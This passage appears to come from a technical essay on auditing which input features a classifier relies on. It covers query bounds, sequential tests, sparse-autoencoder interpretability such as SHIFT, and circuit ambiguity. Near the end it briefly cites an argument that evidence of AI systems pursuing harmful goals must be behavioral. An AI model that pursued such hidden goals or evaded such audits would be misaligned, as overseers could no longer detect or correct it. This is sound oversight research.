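Yadav and colleagues ask only whether a model is sensitive to a given feature at all. Their auditor must answer yes with probability at least 1 − δ if the share of responsive pairs exceeds ε, and must always answer no if there are none. If the share is above zero but no more than ε, either answer is allowed.

Drawing pairs at random meets this standard for any model, but the number of draws grows in proportion to 1/ε. Yadav and colleagues reduce this number by assuming a particular kind of model and requiring its owner to return an explanation with each decision.

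| What the owner returns | Kind of model | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The decision only | Any | About (1/ε) ln(1/δ) pairs |
| The nearest input with the opposite decision | Linear | 1 |
| A region around the input where the decision is the same | Linear, d features | Proportional to d log(1/ε) |
| The path of rules that led to the decision | Decision tree | Proportional to the size of the tree |

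The one-query result holds because a linear classifier has a flat boundary between approvals and refusals, and the shortest path across it runs in the direction of the model's weights. The difference between an input and the nearest input that gets the opposite decision is therefore proportional to the weights. If the branch is the same in both inputs, the model ignores it.

This requires features that can take any value. If A and B can be fractions, AND is linear (refuse when a + b is above 1.5). The nearest opposite of (1, 1) is then just past (0.75, 0.75), so both features change. If the bank may return only real applications, the nearest opposites are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Whichever the bank returns, one feature stays the same, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model ignores it.

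For decision trees, the method took far fewer queries than random testing. On the Adult data set, where the model predicts income and the feature of interest was gender, a tree with 188 nodes took 11 queries on average, compared with 248 for random testing. On credit-default data, a tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 queries instead of 905. All these trees contained the feature, so the figures show how quickly the auditor finds a feature that is present. To be sure that a feature is absent, the auditor has to see every path.

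The tree auditor returns yes as soon as it finds the feature on a path, so it tests for something closer to internal use than to reliance. A tree can split on gender and then make the same decision on both sides, so there may be no responsive pairs.

Explanations must also be true to be useful. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* proves that checking a provider's explanations for basic consistency can take a very large number of queries, especially when there are many features. Yadav and colleagues advise querying random pairs instead if the owner is likely to lie about regions where the decision is constant, because verifying those regions takes more queries than the explanations save. If the owner answers every query with a substitute model, no choice of queries will reveal it.

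Their general method for a finite list of models resembles ISS but stops earlier. It chooses the query that shrinks the list most in the worst case and stops once all remaining models are on the same side of ε. In the loan case, a refusal after a change of branch leaves only the A-reader and OR, which both respond to residence. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model is sensitive to residence can answer yes after that one query.

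An auditor of group outcomes may not need to narrow the list of candidate models much. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) estimate the largest difference in average outcomes between groups, and in their experiments the estimates were accurate while several models still fitted the answers. They count this as an advantage, because companies don't want an audit to give away a copy of their model. But when several models still fit, an accurate measure of disparity may reveal little about which feature the audited model relies on. For example, all four loan models refused the same people in the log.

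### What a finite budget leaves open

Suppose a model uses the branch only for applicants in a narrow income band, so that one pair in 1,000 is responsive. A sample of 300 random pairs would include a responsive one about 26% of the time, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 pairs. With a continuous feature such as income, no finite number of random pairs can show that sensitivity is exactly zero. The exact answers in the table above depend on knowing the kind of model.

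With noisy outputs, the auditor doesn't have to fix the number of queries in advance. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) recommends sequential tests for audits of group fairness, which let the auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The same idea works for paired edits, where the auditor submits pairs that differ only in the branch and keeps those that get different decisions. If the branch has no effect, the two versions in a kept pair are equally likely to be the refused one. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and, for each kept pair, bets half of the current total that the branch 7 version is the refused one. A win multiplies the total by 1.5, and a loss halves it. If the branch has no effect, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching it is good evidence of an effect. Eight wins in a row are enough. If the effect is small or absent,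 the money for queries may run out before the total reaches $20, so running out doesn't show that the branch has no effect.

An ISS audit that runs out of money can still end with a certificate for a smaller radius. Suppose the radius is measured in changed fields, and the smallest permitted edit on which the remaining candidate models disagree changes three. Then those candidates all agree with the real model on every permitted edit of one or two fields, provided that the real model was on the list of candidates.

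Even a complete certificate covers only edits to one starting input. Khanzadeh and colleagues ran a separate audit for each image. A bank's auditor would likewise need one for each applicant, unless the candidates also specify how the model's use of residence and branch varies with the rest of the application.

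## Whether inspecting a model's internals can settle the question

The proof that no log can separate the A-reader from the B-reader covers only inputs and outputs. An auditor who has the model's weights can also inspect the calculation between them, which can differ even when two models reach the same decision. Suppose the bank's model computes w_A·A + w_B·B and refuses the application when the total exceeds 0.5. Weights (w_A, w_B) of (1, 0) make it the A-reader, (0, 1) the B-reader, (1, 1) OR and (0.4, 0.4) AND. The auditor can tell these four models apart by reading the two weights, even if A and B match in every application.

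Inspection saves little effort in such a simple case, because anyone who has the weights can also run the model on a mismatched application. It is more useful when the auditor cannot produce mismatched inputs or does not know which features to vary. For example, if a model takes free text as input, there is no residence column to change, and the auditor has to search thousands of internal values to find out what the model responds to.

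The auditor can also intervene on those values. For a logged applicant at (1, 1), setting the term w_A·A to zero partway through the calculation makes the model do exactly what it would do for an applicant at (0, 1). An internal intervention can therefore create a mismatch between the features even when nobody knows how to write an input that contains it. However, the rest of the network may never have processed such a state, so the worry about extrapolation remains.

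### Behaviorally identical classifiers

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks posed a general version of the auditor's problem, which he calls *discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*. Two classifiers, only one of which works as intended, agree on every input in an ambiguous subset of a wider population. The auditor must say which is more accurate on the wider population and may study their internal values on the ambiguous inputs, but never gets a correctly labeled input on which the two disagree.

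In the hard form of the problem, the auditor may use general text but has no classification inputs from outside the ambiguous set. In the relaxed form, the auditor also has inputs on which the classifiers may disagree, but not the correct labels for them.

The relaxed form is often easy if the auditor only wants to know which feature a model uses. When an application plainly comes from district 7 and branch 3, the model's decision is evidence of which feature it uses, whether or not the decision is right. The problem stays difficult when people cannot tell which features an input has. In Marks's example, one classifier judges whether statements are true, and another judges whether smart people think they are true. The two would disagree on statements that smart people get wrong, but the auditor does not know which statements those are.

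### The SHIFT experiment

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to solve one instance of the hard problem with a method they call SHIFT. It depends on a tool for making a network's internal values readable. A language model represents each word of a text as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A single position in the list, a *neuron*, usually responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites the list **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

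$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each **v**ᵢ is a fixed direction, or *internal feature*, and fᵢ measures how strongly it is present. **b** is the same for every input, and **ε** is the part the dictionary doesn't capture. Training penalizes a large **ε** and a large total of the fᵢ, so only a few internal features are active at a time. Researchers guess what each feature stands for from the words that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

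Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M, a small language model, and dictionaries with 64 times as many entries as there were activations. They trained a simple classifier on top of the model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender and profession were perfectly correlated. The method then had four steps:

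1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance on the ambiguous biographies would change if each internal feature were zero, and keep the most influential ones. There were 67.
2. Have a person judge whether each of these has anything to do with profession. The researchers judged that 55 did not, such as features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. Set those 55 to zero.
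4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies with the 55 features still off.

To see whether this had worked, they used a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They scored the same answers against profession and against gender, much as Scimeca and colleagues had done with color and shape. To find how often the classifier followed profession on mismatched biographies, subtract the gender score from the profession score and add 50 percentage points.

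| Classifier | Profession score | Gender score | Follows profession on mismatched biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.5% |
| 55 internal features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 84.5% |
| 55 off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 93.6% |

The original classifier classified about three quarters of the male nurses and female professors by gender. Switching off the 55 features mostly reversed this, and retraining brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. The choice of features was also about as good as one informed by balanced data. When the researchers used the balanced set to pick the 55 features that contributed most to the gender score, the profession score was again 88.5%. By contrast, almost none of the neurons were interpretable. Even when the researchers used the balanced set to choose 55 neurons,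 switching them off raised the profession score only to 75.5%.

This diagnosis is impressive because the researchers found the problem without labeled biographies of male nurses or female professors. But the diagnosis was qualitative. The researchers could not infer from 55 of 67 influential features concerning gender that the classifier would follow gender 75% of the time. They needed the mismatched biographies to measure that rate.

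### Successors and rivals

Later work has mostly used SHIFT to compare autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, which makes the method much cheaper to repeat. After the researchers tuned its instructions on 60 examples, the judge's agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge tended to miss features related to a concept. The researchers also tried using labels for the unwanted signal to choose features, which is faster but assumes that the auditor already knows what the signal is and can label it separately. *SAEBench* (2025) includes the task in a standard benchmark.

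The choice of dictionary matters a great deal. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained autoencoders further on text resembling the biographies and reported that accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. Part of this gain may come from how they chose features, because they used the balanced set to help, while the 76.0% is identical to the figure Marks and colleagues got with human judgment.

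Their other experiment is more instructive for an auditor. They kept only the first eighth of the dictionary, so many internal features were missing. After they switched off the gender-related features in this smaller dictionary, the gender score was 68.2%, and retraining did not lower it. An auditor with such a dictionary might find some features for gender, remove them all and wrongly conclude that the classifier no longer used gender.

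*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares SHIFT with several competing methods on Pythia-70M and two larger models from Google's Gemma family. The table gives profession scores on balanced data.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
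| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| Probe on internal features | 84.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

(A concept bottleneck lets the classifier see only how closely a text matches each concept on a list. The Pythia scores for SHIFT are the same as in the original paper, so they are probably not a fresh replication.)

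On the Gemma models, switching features off brought the gender score close to 50% but raised the profession score by only 3 to 6 points. Switching them off evidently damaged something the classifier needed to recognize professions. Retraining repaired the damage, and the retrained classifiers did as well as those trained on balanced data. This helps someone who wants a better classifier, but it is less helpful to an auditor because the retrained classifier is not the one under audit.

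CircuitLasso, the method that Yin and colleagues propose, is much faster. On the largest model it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent interpreting features. It is fast because it fits a lasso regression that predicts the profession label from the internal features, then keeps the features with large coefficients. But the regression doesn't use the original classifier. If two classifiers are built on the same language model and give the same labels on the ambiguous biographies, CircuitLasso has the same data for both and must select the same features. It can help build a classifier that ignores gender, but it cannot identify which of two behaviorally identical classifiers uses gender. SHIFT can in principle, because it measures effects on the classifier itself.

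### Where the missing variation came from

Critics of the experiment point out that, besides the matched biographies, the researchers used text from the Pile, a huge general collection, to train the autoencoders and interpret their features. Pythia-70M was also trained on the Pile, which presumably mentions plenty of male nurses and female professors. The variation missing from the biographies may therefore have entered through the language model, the autoencoders or the interpretations of the features.

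Marks replies that the labels, at least, did not depend on it. Some of the features respond only to female pronouns, and he expects anyone could have seen this from the ambiguous biographies alone. He considers it rather crazy, though strictly possible, that such a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses. He concedes that similar hypotheses could be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behavior.

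The reply is convincing for pronouns, but the reason does not apply to every audit. Although gender and profession are perfectly correlated across biographies, "she" and "nurse" are separate words within a biography. An internal feature has a value at each word, so an analyst can see it respond to one and not the other. If two concepts always appeared in the same word, the analyst could not distinguish them this way.

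The reply also leaves open whether an autoencoder could have learned separate features from the ambiguous biographies. Simple geometry suggests it could not if the concepts coincided at every word. Let **v**₁ and **v**₂ be perpendicular directions of length 1, always present together with strength 1. The activations are then either zero or **v**₁ + **v**₂. A dictionary with an entry for each direction needs two coefficients of 1, so the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them needs one coefficient of √2, about 1.41. Both dictionaries reproduce the activations perfectly, but the merged one has a lower penalty, so training favors it.

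With weaker correlations, the width of the dictionary matters. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained autoencoders on artificial data with two correlated features. An autoencoder with room for only one feature often mixed in part of the other, because this reduced the average error, while one with room for both separated them. In real language models, they found less mixing in wider dictionaries, but some remained even with 65,536 entries.

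In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic, then made positive sentiment and scientific topics coincide more and more often in the data used to train interpretability tools. *Probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to read a concept off the activations, held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then got worse. They note that no method can be expected to separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, though in theory a couple of examples that break the correlation are enough. One kind of autoencoder did hold up at a correlation of 1. It learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, which an ordinary autoencoder does not use, and its theoretical guarantee depends on how concepts change within those pairs.

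For the bank, much depends on how the model receives its information. If residence and branch are in separate columns, the first layer has separate weights for them, regardless of the training data. A network that reads scanned forms and was trained only on matched applications may have merged "district 7" and "branch 7" into one internal feature, and it had no general text from which to learn the difference.

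### What an internal feature stands for

Even a clean internal feature needs a label, and the label can be ambiguous in the same way as the audit data. Marks expects SHIFT to fail for this reason on classifiers of statements. An analyst might find a feature that is active on true statements, but if smart people also believe all of those statements, "true" and "believed by smart people" describe the feature equally well. Choosing between these labels is as hard as the original question about the model.

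Number theory has an example of such a feature. Fermat's test for whether n is prime is to choose a number a and check whether dividing aⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Every prime passes, provided that it does not divide a, and most other numbers fail for most choices of a. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a that shares no factor with it. Suppose a network learned Fermat's test from data that contained no numbers like 561. An analyst who looked at which numbers activate the relevant unit would label it "prime", which would fit all the data but misdescribe the unit. Someone who worked out the unit's calculation could discover the mistake, which is why Marks would like researchers to interpret features by their role in the network as well as by examples.

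A dictionary also isn't generally guaranteed to contain the right units. Recovering a unique sparse description requires the dictionary to meet certain conditions, such as having no two entries that point in nearly the same direction. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether autoencoders learn dictionaries that allow such recovery.

### Finding a feature is not showing that the model uses it

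An auditor cannot conclude that the classifier relies on gender just because a probe can predict gender from the activations. A language model's activations encode many properties of a text that a classifier built on the model may not use. Two classifiers built on the same unaltered language model receive the same activations, so a probe gives the same result for both, even if one uses gender and the other uses profession.

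A probe trained on perfectly correlated data cannot distinguish the correlated features. In the ambiguous biographies, the labels for gender and profession are the same list of zeros and ones, so probes trained on them in the same way would be identical.

To show that a model uses a concept, the auditor has to intervene on the model's internals, and the results can differ from what correlations suggest. Mueller and colleagues found that most internal features were sensitive to just one concept when scored by correlation. But when they *steered* the model by changing the feature most closely tied to a concept, they often changed other concepts too. Concepts were also spread over several features, and probes generally needed about ten features before their performance stopped improving. Switching off one feature labeled "gender" may therefore remove something besides gender while leaving part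 of gender in place.

Interventions can mislead in other ways. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons with a strong effect on the answer. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions hardly changed the preference. These neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, and the model apparently needed that constant signal to answer any of them. On its own, the zeroing result would have looked like good evidence that the neurons held the answer.

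SHIFT also sets features to zero, but the danger is probably smaller there because a sparse feature is zero most of the time. An auditor can still use Yavuz's check. If an internal feature represents gender, replacing its value in a woman's biography with one from another woman's biography should barely change the output, while a value from a man's biography should change it. But in the ambiguous set every man is also a professor, so a feature for profession would pass the same test.

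An intervention with no effect is weak evidence as well. The auditor may have changed a unit that the model does not use, as in the bypass networks of Khanzadeh and colleagues, or the model may have a second unit that does the same job. Yavuz found such redundancy in two-step riddles, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in the values of 12 neurons from the first step ("Who is the main character?") made three language models favor Simba over Scar. Across all the riddles, such copying reversed the models' preference in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to reverse the preference.

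### Whether there is one correct explanation

Redundancy raises the question of whether a network has a single correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 *circuits* in it, parts that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could read the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways.

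They also started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behave like the steps of each. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in that comparison had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

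Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that uniqueness may not matter, because an explanation that predicts what the model will do, and lets people change it, can be useful even if others do equally well. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, since having one more neuron hardly refutes a rival. They accept that the problem may disappear in large networks trained on rich data, but think this needs to be shown. Yavuz's results suggest that the problem sometimes remains in pretrained language models, though less often when the model is confident. Overlap-free alternatives existed in 13 of 15 low-confidence cases and 4 of 13 high-confidence cases, at a cutoff that Yavuz chose after seeing some of the data.

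These results are less of a problem for an auditor who wants to know which features a model relies on. All of the roughly 45,000 circuit interpretations of the XOR network describe a function whose output changes whenever either input alone changes, so they all imply that the network relies on both. The weights determine the model's output on every input, and therefore which features it relies on. The interpretations differ in how they say the network uses those features internally.

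Circuits can disagree about which feature the model relies on if the auditor tests them only on matched inputs. In the OR model with weights (1, 1), deleting the connection from the branch leaves a circuit that refuses exactly the residents of district 7. Deleting the connection from residence instead leaves one that refuses exactly the people who applied at branch 7. Both circuits reproduce all 10,000 logged decisions, so an auditor who stopped at the first would report that the model uses residence, and one who stopped at the second would report that it uses the branch. Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem because their test data for XOR included all four combinations of inputs.

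### From an internal finding to a behavioral check

Sometimes internal evidence is enough by itself, and then it can be stronger than any number of queries. If every weight leading out of the district column is zero, no applicant exists for whom changing that column alone would change the decision. An auditor can be equally sure about a decision tree or a short formula after reading it from start to finish. (The model might still get residence from another column, such as the postcode.)

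In a large network, a finding usually depends on a dictionary, a label and a choice of intervention, any of which can be wrong, so the natural next step is to use the finding to predict how the model will behave on mismatched inputs. For the biographies, the pronoun features suggest that changing the pronouns and name in a female nurse's biography would change the classifier's output from "nurse" to "professor". The auditor can test this without a biography of a real male nurse, but might not have thought of pronouns without the internal finding. If the output changes and the edit meets the conditions for a fair test, the classifier relies on those words. If the output doesn't change, the label may be wrong, or the classifier may be using other signs of gender.

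Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* makes a related argument about AI systems that may be pursuing harmful goals. It argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to persuade people to take costly action, such as withdrawing a system, but that internals can help researchers find inputs on which the system visibly misbehaves. It also cautions that almost any model may look bad if someone searches hard enough for an incriminating input. This applies to audits too, so an auditor should write down the predicted result before running the edit and report how many edits they tried.

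Auditors can't run a behavioral check for every question. To test whether a classifier that judges statements relies on truth or on what smart people believe, an auditor would need a statement that is true but that all smart people, including its author, believe to be false. Nobody can knowingly write one. The auditor may then have only internal evidence, and its value depends on whether the analyst can tell a feature for truth from a feature for belief. In the loan case, the auditor can use two invented applications to confirm or refute whatever the weights suggest about residence and branch.
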